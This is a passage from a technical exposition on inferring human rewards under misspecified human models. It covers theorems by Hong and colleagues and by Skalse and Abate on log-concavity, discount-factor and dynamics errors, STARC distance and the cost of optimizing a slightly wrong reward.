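The person in this example picks a point in the strip once in 500 tries. If the learner watched her many times, it would infer the average of her choices, about 0.998, and be almost exactly right. The quirk is fitted to data already observed, and Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial. Their theorem rules out a guarantee based on model error alone, but it gives no reason to expect that ordinary biases look like this. The construction also depends on continuous actions. When there are only a few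 possible actions, each observed action makes up a definite share of the person's behaviour, so for a given human model the quirk must add at least a minimum amount of KL divergence.

### What log-concavity demands

Strong log-concavity restores a guarantee. For every action in every situation, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against θ, must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Each action must therefore be most probable in one region of values, and its log-probability must fall faster the further θ moves from that region. The soft spot breaks this condition because the probability of choosing 0.2 falls steadily as θ rises from 0.2, then jumps up at θ = 1.

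If both the person's real policy and the human model are strongly log-concave with constant c, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected reward error ≤ (2/c) × averaged model error.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ that minimizes the human model's average log loss on the person's actions. No θ can have a loss below the entropy of the person's choices, and the loss at the true θ exceeds that floor by exactly the model error. The loss at the true θ is therefore higher than the loss at the inferred θ by at most the model error. Strong log-concavity makes the loss rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the inferred θ, so the squared distance between the inferred and true θ is at most 2/c times the model error.

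The bound can be close to the real error, as a choice between two options shows. Suppose one option is worth θ to the person and the other is worth nothing, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and its true value is 1. Her β is 1, so she takes the better option 73.1 per cent of the time. The learner assumes a β of 1.1, which predicts 75.0 per cent, and the KL divergence is about 0.00097. The learner therefore infers that θ is 1/1.1, or 0.909, a squared error of 0.0083. Here c is 0.197, so the theorem bounds the squared error at 0.0098.

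The bound is linear in KL divergence, but the reward error is a squared distance. Under the bound, bringing the inferred weights ten times closer to the true ones therefore requires a KL divergence a hundred times smaller. Because small differences in probability also enter the KL divergence roughly as squares, those differences need to shrink only about tenfold.

The constant c matters more, and it depends on how decisive the person is. In the same two-option choice with a β of 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person takes the better option, so it approaches zero as they stop making mistakes.

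| Largest value θ may take | Probability of the better option at that value | c | Multiplier, 2/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 10 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.045 | 44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 301 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 44,000 |

Chan and colleagues found this difficulty with perfectly rational people. To tell a θ of 9 from a θ of 10, the learner must distinguish a mistake rate of about 1 in 8,000 from one of about 1 in 22,000, and a tiny flaw in its human model can shift the predicted rate by more than that difference.

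*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the curvature of the inference loss to measure how much an environment reveals about each part of a reward. Where the curvature is zero in some direction, changing the reward in that direction doesn't change the expert's behaviour, so no amount of data from that environment helps. Potential shaping is one such change, and changing the reward in unreachable situations is another. Strong log-concavity therefore fails for a learner that allows a separate, unrestricted reward for every action in every situation. It can hold only if the designer restricts the reward to a few features whose weights all affect behaviour. The theorem doesn't cover the mistake of leaving out a feature that matters.

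The condition can fail even when the reward has a single unknown weight, and Hong and colleagues give a counterexample from navigation on a three-by-three grid. An invented example shows how such a failure can arise. Suppose someone can walk north straight home, east to a coffee kiosk, or north past her home to an excellent café. These walks subtract 1, 3 and 8 from her reward, respectively. The weight θ is how much she cares about coffee. The kiosk's coffee adds θ and the café's adds 2θ, so the three plans are worth −1, θ − 3 and 2θ − 8.

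If θ is below 2 she does best to go home, between 2 and 5 to visit the kiosk, and above 5 to walk to the café. Going north is therefore the best first step for people who care very little about coffee and for people who care a great deal. If she chooses among the plans with a β of 1, she starts north with probability 0.88 when θ is 0, 0.31 when θ is 3.5 and 0.88 again when θ is 7. If a learner that allows values from 0 to 7 sees only that she always sets off north, 0 and 7 explain this equally well, and the slightest error in the human model determines which one it infers. The example has only two first steps and ordinary behaviour, so this danger doesn't depend on continuous actions or on a quirk fitted to the data. Seeing where she ends up would distinguish the two values, which suggests that the condition is more plausible when the learner observes whole courses of action than when it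 observes only parts of them.

Whether typical human behaviour is log-concave in its values is an open question. Skalse and Abate call the condition "rather opaque" and complain that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. The criticism is fair, because the theorem replaces a question about human biases with one about the shape of a likelihood, which someone still has to check for each human model. The designer can compute this shape for the learner's own model, but the shape of the real person's policy is much harder to check.

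### Wrong beliefs and short horizons

Two corollaries apply the theorem to particular biases. The first covers a person whose beliefs about the effects of her actions differ from those the learner attributes to her, like the simulated user who had mixed up the direction buttons. The second covers myopia, where she discounts the future more steeply than the learner assumes. In each case, Hong and colleagues bound the model error by the size of the learner's mistake, which is the gap between the two sets of transition probabilities or between the two discount factors. The stability theorem then converts this into a bound on the reward error, which tightens as the learner's assumption about the bias improves.

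However, the bound on model error can be too large to be useful. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it is 400. A model that uses no information about the person and gives each action a probability of one quarter never has a KL divergence above ln 4, or about 1.4. The bound is therefore uninformative even when the learner's discount factor for the person is off by only 0.01, and the learner must still multiply it by 2/c to bound the reward error.

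The cause is the long horizon. A reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 50 at 0.98. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor can therefore change the value of a plan by 50 times the largest single reward. Wrong beliefs can have much the same effect: if a person discounts at 0.99 but thinks the rewards have a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, she also values them at about 50. These figures describe a worst case, and the real model error may be far below the bound. But even when reward error grows in proportion to model error, the constant of proportionality can be too large for the bound to be useful.

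### Gridworlds, a lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested how reward error behaves under less contrived biases. They used three gridworlds, small maps where a simulated person moves from square to square and each move goes astray 30 per cent of the time. For continuous control, they also simulated biases in Lunar Lander, the game from Reddy and colleagues' experiment.

They also collected play from ten people, trained a policy to copy it, and used this cloned policy in place of the human. This was sensible because calculating the KL divergence requires the probability of every action, including those the player didn't take, and these probabilities can't be observed in a real player. The results agreed with the stability theorem in both the discrete and the continuous tasks. Better human models went with more accurate rewards, and the very large errors described by the instability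 theorem did not dominate.

This is useful evidence that the bad cases aren't everywhere, although it comes from a handful of small tasks. A policy that imitates ten people at once probably also smooths away the individual quirks most likely to mislead a learner. The policy may also differ from human behaviour wherever it copies people inaccurately.

The experiments measure reward error but don't strongly optimize the inferred reward, so they cannot show how much true reward a person would lose. A squared error of 0.04 in the weight on speed might mean a weight of 1.2 instead of 1, which would change a driver's route very little, or −0.1 instead of 0.1, which would turn a mild liking for speed into a mild dislike. In a later talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) argues that imperfect reward models do limited harm partly because current agents can't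 optimize them very well in new situations. Agents have become much more capable since that talk in October 2024.

### People who are still learning

The theorem also assumes the person's policy is fixed, although people often find out what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that observes someone who is still learning. In one example, a film recommender's user tries several genres before she discovers that she likes thrillers most. The recommender observes what she watches but not how much she enjoys it.

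The first result assumes only that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average enjoyment she misses by not always choosing the best genre shrinks to zero. The predictor can then learn her favourite genre but little else. In the proof, a viewer watches thrillers from the first evening and never stops. She may like all genres equally, or she may like only thrillers. Both possibilities fit her behaviour perfectly, so whatever the predictor infers, it will stay wrong in one of the two cases forever. Recommending well is easier. If the predictor always assumes that she values only her latest choice, its recommendations will lose her almost no more enjoyment than her own choices do.

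The predictor can do better if the person's mistakes are informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues next assume that she chooses with Boltzmann noise according to her current estimate of each option, and that her estimates approach her true tastes over time. The predictor does not account for her learning. It counts how often she has chosen each option and infers the reward that would make a Boltzmann-rational expert choose with those frequencies. Its model of her is therefore wrong, but becomes less wrong as she gains experience.

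With high probability, the error in the inferred value of any option is then at most the sum of two parts. The first comes from the limited number of observations and shrinks as they accumulate. The second is the average error of her own estimates so far, divided by κ, the probability of the rarest option. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the smaller of its observed frequency and its frequency once she has finished learning.) If her estimates have been off by 0.05 on average and κ is 0.1, the second part is 0.5. As before, reward error stays proportional to the error in the human model, and the multiplier, 1/κ, is large when the person seldom makes informative choices. The predictor's error tends to zero as long as her average error does and κ does not.

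The result extends to tasks with many situations, provided that errors in rarely visited situations count for less. It requires the correct β and a person whose behaviour converges to Boltzmann behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Boltzmann behaviour is not a realistic account of bounded rationality, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option. They only conjecture the corresponding guarantees for a Boltzmann learner under two other measures, the divergence between the inferred and true policies and the reward lost by following the inferred policy.

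*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes much more about how the agent learns. Its agent improves its policy by small gradient steps, using a known algorithm and a known learning rate, so each change in behaviour carries information about the reward. An error in a constant learning rate would be fairly harmless. The size of each step is proportional to the reward, so assuming twice the true rate would halve every inferred reward without changing their order. A more serious problem arises if the person doesn't learn by gradient steps, which is probably true of most people.

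### Errors that more data cannot remove

Recent work has found similar proportional bounds in other settings. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that learns from people's comparisons of two stretches of behaviour but can't see everything that matters, such as a user's mood or intentions. It infers this hidden state using a learned model of how the state changes. Errors in that model distort the system's beliefs about the hidden state, then the features it uses to explain each comparison, and finally the reward it learns. Their bound on the reward error has three terms. The first vanishes as comparisons accumulate, the second comes from the faulty model and remains even with more comparisons, and the third comes from a mathematical device that keeps the estimate stable.

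The second term stays under control if the influence of past states fades quickly. Otherwise, each mistaken belief adds error to the next. When the signal distributions for any two hidden states overlap by at least half, the condition requires the next-state distributions from any two present states to overlap by more than 60 per cent. Moods may change that fast, but a person's long-term goals don't. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so worlds that change more slowly might still be safe. Like strong log-concavity, though, it is a substantial assumption about the world, and a small model error doesn't guarantee it.

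*Inferring Transferable Rewards* bounds the true reward lost when a system optimizes the inferred reward in a new environment. If the learner has the expert's noise level wrong, for example, the bound still holds with an extra error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This is more directly useful than a bound on the distance between parameters, but it depends on a linear reward with known features, and it is weak when the expert is systematically far from optimal.

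Many other guarantees cover only sampling error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the errors in estimating a policy and then its reward, assuming that a standard noisy-rational model generated the behaviour. If that assumption is false, the method still converges on a well-defined reward, but it may not be the agent's own. Remaining uncertain about the reward doesn't solve this. Dragan recommends such uncertainty because it protects learners against accidental correlations in the data, but she adds that systematically biased feedback will still lead them to very wrong conclusions.

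One response is to infer rewards without assuming a human model. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite Hong and colleagues' instability theorem as evidence that reward inference is brittle. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. With enough data, and under standard assumptions, the method gives the best inference that the behaviour allows, even if the behaviour is far from optimal. In their tests it came close to the best possible score on an existing benchmark of suboptimal behaviour, and it also did well on simulated robot tasks. The method requires examples of behaviour whose true rewards are already known. The people the system later meets must also behave like those in the training data, so wrong assumptions about whom the examples represent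 can replace wrong assumptions about bias.

For learners that do rely on a model, the direction of an error can matter as much as its size. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers language models used in place of human raters, and finds that the effect on the inferred reward depends on how a judge's errors line up with the features that the reward uses. Suppose two judges each disagree with people on 5 per cent of comparisons. One makes mistakes unrelated to any feature, which mostly blur the estimate. The other's errors always favour the longer answer, so the learner concludes that people value length. The choice of comparisons also matters, since repeatedly comparing answers of very different lengths gives the second judge's bias more opportunities to distort the estimate.

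## Why a tiny model error can permit a large reward error

Hong and colleagues' linear bound requires every part of the reward to influence behaviour. In most environments some parts don't, and a learner that considers all possible rewards will find many that predict the person's behaviour exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how a slight mistake in the human model affects such a learner. Skalse and Abate write that misspecification may be practically insurmountable if such a mistake can produce a large error in the reward.

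Whether a small model error can cause a large reward error depends on the kind of error. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learner assuming Boltzmann rationality can be wrong about a person's mistakes in many ways and still infer what is best for her. But their 2024 paper on the sensitivity of inverse reinforcement learning proved that if the learner has the wrong discount factor, or is wrong about what actions lead to, the inferred reward can be very far from the true one, however small the error.

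### What it means to tolerate a mistake

As before, a person with true reward R* follows the policy g(R*). The learner models the person with f and infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate give the learner unlimited data, so it knows the policy exactly. They call f robust to misspecification with g if R_h is guaranteed to be close to R*, whatever R* is.

The 2023 paper uses two standards of closeness. By the lenient standard, R_h must have the same optimal policies as R*. By the strict standard, it must rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst. Neither standard separates a near miss from a disaster, so the 2024 paper replaces them with a distance between rewards and a threshold ε. The model f is then ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions:

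1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce.
4. f and g are not the same.

Condition 1 is the guarantee. Condition 2 requires the learner to do well when its human model is right, which excludes cases where the person's behaviour happens to avoid the model's blind spots. Condition 3 ensures that some reward fits the behaviour the learner observes. For example, a model in which people never make mistakes can't explain someone who does. Condition 4 just keeps the word "misspecification" meaningful.

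### Changes in reward that leave behaviour alone

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where the function Φ assigns a number to each situation.

Redistribution over next states is a similar change for actions with uncertain results. It raises the reward for one result and lowers the reward for another so that the expected reward stays the same. For example, someone who cares only about expected reward is indifferent between a coin toss that pays 1 either way and one that pays 1,001 for heads and −999 for tails.

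Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if you can turn one into the other by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Only shaping and redistribution leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour unchanged. Multiplying her rewards changes her behaviour because she makes fewer mistakes when the stakes are higher.

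A learner with the right Boltzmann model is therefore uncertain only about things that don't affect the ranking. However, the discount factor determines which shapings cancel, and the probabilities of the results determine which redistributions cancel. A learner that has either wrong treats the wrong set of changes as harmless.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In an environment with finitely many situations and actions, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each combination of situation, action and next situation. The straight-line distance between two such lists (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 moves the list a long way but leaves the ranking unchanged. If all the rewards are within 0.001 of zero, flipping their signs hardly moves the list but reverses the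 ranking, so a system that optimized the new list would choose the worst policy available.

Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead, which Skalse and other colleagues had introduced in 2023. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each reward function, consider all the versions that potential shaping and redistribution can produce, and take the shortest, meaning the one closest to zero in straight-line distance. This removes everything that has no bearing on the ranking.
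2. Divide each result by its own length, so that scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If θ is the angle between the two results of step 2, the distance is sin(θ/2), so a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A distance of 0.5 also separates any reward function with preferences from one that is indifferent between all policies. By Skalse and Abate's own formula, the distance between two unrelated (orthogonal) reward functions is 0.71, although they describe it as roughly 0.5. An error of 0.5 is still very large.

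A small STARC distance also limits the regret from optimizing the wrong reward, which is the main reason for using it. The distance depends on the environment and discount factor, as do the harmless changes it removes. An older and more widely used measure, EPIC, doesn't remove redistribution. Two reward functions that rank every policy identically can have an EPIC distance close to the maximum of 1, so by that measure even a learner with a perfect Boltzmann model would fail.

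### What the standard human models tolerate

The Boltzmann model can be very wrong about how a person makes mistakes and still meet the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner using it will infer the right optimal policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, however they distribute their mistakes among the other actions.

Suppose three options are worth 3, 2 and 0 to a person, who picks them 60, 10 and 30 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes a β of 1 infers that the first option is better than the second by ln 6, or 1.79, and better than the third by ln 2, or 0.69. It identifies the best option correctly but reverses the order of the other two. A system acting on the inferred reward would still choose the best option when it is available, but otherwise it would choose the option worth 0 over the one worth 2.

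For a person with a given reward function, the learner gets the optimal policies right if and only if she takes the best action more often than any worse one. "Best" means best over the whole future, at the right discount factor. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because she relaxes on the first day nine times out of ten when writing her paper would be slightly better.

Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so a learner that assumes half the true β infers rewards twice as large as the true ones, and the ranking stays the same. Hong and colleagues' squared distance counts this as a reward error, while the STARC distance is zero. The result holds even if the true β depends on the person's reward function, but β must be the same in every situation. If someone chooses carefully about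 money and carelessly about food, the theorem guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, but not that it ranks all policies correctly.

The 2024 paper extends this to any threshold ε. For the Boltzmann model, it shows that a bias is tolerable if and only if, whatever the person's reward function, she behaves as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. A shopper with a slightly exaggerated dislike of high prices could meet this condition if her choices otherwise followed the Boltzmann rule, because the bias would then amount to a small change in her values.

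In another common human model, maximal causal entropy, people maximize their reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. By the strict standard, the only error this model tolerates is a wrong weight on the bonus.

The optimality model, which assumes that people never make mistakes, is not robust to any misspecification by either standard. Even when the model is correct, a learner using it usually cannot determine the full ranking, because a perfectly rational person reveals only which actions are best. A finite environment has finitely many sets of best actions but infinitely many reward functions with different rankings, so many of these reward functions must produce the same behaviour. The only exception is an environment with one situation and two actions.

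### A wrong beta with few demonstrations

These results assume unlimited data. With limited data, an error in β hurts the learner's results, and the direction of the error matters. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a Bayesian learner on small gridworlds. They chose four values of β that gave distinct behaviour, ranging from random to optimal. For each simulated demonstrator, the learner assumed each of the four values in turn, after 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. They repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds and measured the gap between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner gave to the truly best action.

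With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed that the demonstrator was less reliable than she was. Overall, slightly underestimating β appeared better than overestimating it. β matters here partly because the learner's prior makes some sizes of reward more plausible than others, so the learner can't freely double the reward to make up for halving β.

A simple calculation suggests why underestimating β is safer. Suppose an option is worth either 1 or −1 to someone, with equal prior probability, and she can take it or leave it. If her β is 1, she makes the better choice 73 per cent of the time. After seeing one choice, a learner with the right β should give odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, that she chose correctly. A learner that assumes a β of 0.5 gives odds of 1.6 to 1, so it learns slowly. A learner that assumes a β of 5 gives odds of 148 to 1, so when she makes a mistake,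 which happens 27 per cent of the time, it becomes almost certain of the wrong value. Seeing more of her choices would eventually correct this error.

The gridworld experiment gives modest evidence for leaning towards a low β when demonstrations are scarce. It appears in a supplement that may not have gone through peer review, and it measures action probabilities rather than the distance between rewards.

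### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

Errors in beta do unusually little harm to the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate use an environment with three places to show why errors in the discount factor can do more. Someone starts at A and can go to C either directly or through B.

Suppose a person discounts rewards by a factor of 0.90 per step. Whatever the original rewards were, adding 900 to the reward for going from A to B and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for going from B to C doesn't change her choices. At A, the loss of 1,000 one step later counts as a loss of 900, which exactly cancels the gain, so the route through B is as attractive as before. At B, she has only one way to go.

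The same is true of any amount x. Adding 0.90x to the reward for the first step and subtracting x from the reward for the second is potential shaping with Φ(B) = x. It leaves her behaviour unchanged, so x can't be inferred from her behaviour. At a discount factor of 0.90 this doesn't matter, since every value of x gives the same ranking of policies.

At a discount factor of 0.91, the loss of 1,000 counts as 910 and no longer cancels the gain of 900. This lowers the value of going through B by 10 relative to the other route, or by 0.01x in general. If going through B was better by 5, it is now worse by 5. If x is −1,000, the relative value of going through B rises by 10 instead. The unknown x, which made no difference at 0.90, can therefore decide which route is best.

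Small errors in the discount factor are dangerous because behaviour leaves much of the reward undetermined. The undetermined part does not affect the ranking of policies under the correct discount factor, but it does under a slightly different one, and the behaviour does not limit the size of that effect.

The same example shows how Skalse and Abate prove their theorem. One person's entire reward is 900 for the first step and −1,000 for the second, and another person's is −900 for the first and 1,000 for the second. If both discount at 0.90, the route through B is worth exactly 0 to each of them, the same as going straight to C, so they behave identically. At 0.91, however, the first reward function ranks going straight to C above going through B, and the second ranks them the other way round. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1. A learner that assumes 0.91 sees the same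 behaviour from both people and infers the same reward for both. Because their actual reward functions are 1 apart, the learner's reward error must be at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

By the theorem, if the true and assumed discount factors differ at all, the human model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where actions affect what happens next, and for every human model that is unaffected by potential shaping, including the Boltzmann, optimality and maximal causal entropy models. The size of the gap doesn't matter because the STARC distance doesn't depend on scale. With discount factors of 0.90 and 0.9001, the two people's preferences at 0.9001 are a hundred times weaker but still exactly opposite.

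Skalse and Abate had shown in 2023 that a wrong discount factor removes any guarantee of inferring exactly the right optimal policies, but they wrote that the results would "presumably" be similar if the discount factors were nearly equal. The 2024 theorem shows that this is not guaranteed, though similar results may still be common. The guarantee would matter in practice because published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and nobody can expect to know a person's discount factor exactly.

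A large reward error also doesn't mean that a system will immediately act badly. The theorem compares the true and inferred rewards at the same discount factor. If the system instead stays in the environment where it learned and plans with the same wrong factor of 0.91, the inferred reward fits the person's choices at that factor, so the action the system ranks highest is the one she takes most often. If she is Boltzmann-rational, that is also the best action for her, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel out.

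The model error and the reward error stop cancelling when the system uses the reward in a different setting. The same outcomes may arrive after different delays, or the designers may decide that the person's impatience is a bias and have the system plan more patiently on her behalf. Skalse and Abate show that changing the discount factor or the environmental dynamics removes the guarantee even if the human model was perfect.

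### Slightly wrong odds

An error in the dynamics, meaning the probability of each outcome given an action, has the same effect. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and we add x to the reward for success and subtract x from the reward for failure. The expected reward is unchanged, so a learner cannot infer x from the person's behaviour. If the probability of success is 0.51 instead of 0.50, the change raises the expected reward by 0.02x, which is 20 when x is 1,000.

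Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong belief about the dynamics, even a slight error in a single transition, also rules out any guarantee of a reward error below 0.5. Two reward functions can then predict the same behaviour even though one favours taking the affected action as often as possible and the other as rarely as possible.

They also give a less artificial example on a grid. On slippery ground, a person who tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal, and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 is 1. Trying to go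 left earns an average of −1, and trying to go up or down earns an average of 0, so the person would behave the same way with either reward function. On firm ground, where she always moves in the direction she intends, she would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

The example shows that the ambiguity doesn't require huge rewards, since all the rewards in it lie between −2 and 2. But most people who walk to the right are not hoping to slip diagonally, and the difference between slippery and firm ground is more than a tiny error.

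### Behaviour that is almost as predicted

The next result covers any mistake that changes behaviour only slightly. Suppose two very different reward functions, R₁ and R₂, lead to nearly the same policy under the human model. Imagine a population in which people with reward R₁ behave as the model predicts for R₂, and vice versa. Everyone's behaviour is close to the prediction, but the learner mistakes each reward function for the other. A human model is therefore robust to such mistakes only if reward functions that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart.

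Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model guarantees a small reward error when the model error is small, if the STARC distance measures the reward error. In a continuous model, a tiny change in the reward makes only a tiny change in behaviour. The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models are both continuous. Suppose one person values an option at 0.001 and another values it at −0.001, compared with an alternative worth 0. In a Boltzmann model with a β of 1, the first picks it 50.025 per cent of the time and the second 49.975 per cent. Their preferences are opposite, but their behaviour differs by only 0.05 percentage points, which is about the standard error of a learner's estimate after a million observations.

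Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even if every reward function must have some minimum length, a requirement meant to exclude people who hardly care about anything. Adding a large potential shaping, such as 900 for one step and −1,000 for the next, makes a reward function as long as required without affecting any choice.

A better requirement would be a minimum length for the part of the reward that affects the ranking (the result of step 1 in the STARC calculation), because this blocks the construction. If that part also has a maximum length, the Boltzmann model regains some tolerance of small changes in behaviour, because the inferred ranking then varies continuously with the observed policy. Both limits are assumptions about the person, and in effect they exclude people who choose almost at random and people who almost never make mistakes.

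### How much a worst case proves

All these theorems concern the worst case. A single pair of reward functions can make a human model non-robust, even if the inferred reward would be accurate for people with almost any other reward function. The theorems don't establish how likely a large error is.

A prior can therefore weaken these results. Suppose the prior restricts x in the three-place example to values between −100 and 100. Changing the discount factor from 0.90 to 0.91 then moves the comparison by at most 1, which can't reverse a preference of 5. Skalse and Abate make this point more generally. Suppose the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards with probability 95 per cent, and the learner picks its answer from that set. If the model is ε-robust within the set, the reward error is at most ε with probability at least 95 per cent.

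The protection from a limit on x depends on the length of the delay and the person's patience. In the table, the change subtracts x from a later reward and adds an immediate reward that exactly compensates for the loss at the person's own discount factor. The last column shows how large x must be to move the comparison by 10 at the discount factor the learner assumes.

| True discount factor | Assumed discount factor | Delay in steps | x needed |
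|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.901 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 10 | about 245 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 70 | about 40 |

A learner could reasonably rule out a hidden shift of 10,000 when ordinary preferences are worth about 5, but a shift of 40 over seventy steps is much harder to rule out. Many important decisions have the same structure as these shifts. A loan brings a gain now and a larger loss later, and a degree or a course of medical treatment does the reverse. The prior helps most in short tasks, where a wrong discount factor does little damage anyway.

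The set of likely rewards also has to contain the true one. Skalse and Abate point out that their negative result on discounting can disappear if it is known that only one transition carries any reward. This restriction helps because it rules out every trade-off between present and future reward, so the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal.

Experimental results are more encouraging than the theorems. Skalse and Abate cite Chan and colleagues' finding that a better human model can reduce the error in the inferred reward. But those simulations used a short list of candidate rewards, which acts as a strong prior and rules out an enormous hidden x. A large neural network could represent many such shifts.

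### Why the linear bound still holds

Hong and colleagues proved that reward error is at most proportional to model error. This result and the theorem on discount factors are both correct, although they seem to contradict each other. The three-place example shows how both can be true.

Suppose the learner knows that going to B and going straight to C earn nothing, so only the reward for going from B to C is unknown. That reward is actually 10, which is worth 9 at A to a person whose discount factor is 0.90. A learner with the right β can work out this value of 9 from how often she goes through B. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.91, it infers a reward of 9/0.91, or 9.89, which is about 1 per cent too low.

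Now suppose the learner knows neither the reward for the first step, r₁, nor the reward for the second, r₂. It can infer only that r₁ + 0.91r₂ = 9. Rewards of 0 and 9.89 fit, but so do −901 and 1,000, or 919 and −1,000. The person and the mistake about her discount factor are the same as before, but the learner now has to infer two numbers from one observed preference.

The linear bound requires strong log-concavity, which rules out the second case. Changing r₁ and r₂ along the line r₁ + 0.91r₂ = 9 doesn't change any probability, so the curvature c is zero and the multiplier 2/c has no finite value. Hong and colleagues' theorem therefore assumes that potential shaping and redistribution can't change the reward without changing the predicted behaviour, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorems depend on their being able to do so.

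How reward error is measured also matters. Skalse and Abate show in effect that a straight-line error guarantees a small STARC distance only if it is small compared with the part of the true reward that affects the ranking. A squared error of 0.04 is a straight-line error of 0.2. If the relevant part of the true reward has length 1, the STARC distance is at most about 0.1, but if its length is 0.1, the same error can reverse the ranking completely. The linear bound therefore gives a designer a useful guarantee only if the designer also knows that the person's preferences are strong enough to make the remaining error small by comparison.

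### When the right human model is not enough

All of this assumes exponential discounting, in which a person discounts the future by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounters, who give a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that for such people even a correct human model is generally not enough to infer the right optimal policy.

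In their example, a person with k equal to 1 is deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefits 30. At home, she values joining and then exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. At the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. With any other kind, the best policy isn't obvious, because her preferences about the same choice can change over time.

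In a variation on the example, two people with different rewards behave identically. Suppose that at each point the first person values her options by the best plan she can see from there, and chooses with Boltzmann noise and a β of 1. She joins 73 per cent of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27 per cent of the time. A second person chooses in the same way, but she enjoys being a member (worth 1), dislikes exercise (−1), and gets nothing from it afterwards. At home, her best plan is to join and then leave, which is worth 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −1. Both people have the same choice probabilities, so no amount of data from this environment could distinguish them.

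The first person planned to get fit and failed to keep to the plan, while the second never wanted to exercise. Judged by what each wants while at home, the best policy for the first is to join and exercise, and for the second to join and leave. A learner with the correct hyperbolic model can't distinguish the two people from their behavior. A learner that assumes exponential discounting would always infer that leaving is best, because under that assumption the action a person takes most often is the best one for them.

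## What optimizing a slightly wrong reward costs in a fixed environment

Suppose the inferred reward is within a known distance of what the person really values, and a system searches for policies that score highly on this proxy in the same environment and with the same discount factor. The possible loss then depends on how the designers measured the error, not on what caused it. A small STARC distance limits the loss however hard the system optimizes, but if only the average error on the training data is known to be small, a thorough search can find a policy that loses everything the person cares about.

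### A limit that holds at any pressure

Let J(π) be the total discounted true reward that policy π earns on average. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proved that every environment with finitely many situations and actions has a constant U with the following property. If the proxy rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (J_max − J_min) × d.

Here d is the STARC distance between the true reward and the proxy, and J_max and J_min are the true rewards of the best and worst policies. The formula includes the range J_max − J_min because rewards have no natural unit. A loss of 3 is serious if the best and worst policies differ by 6, but trivial if they differ by 6,000.

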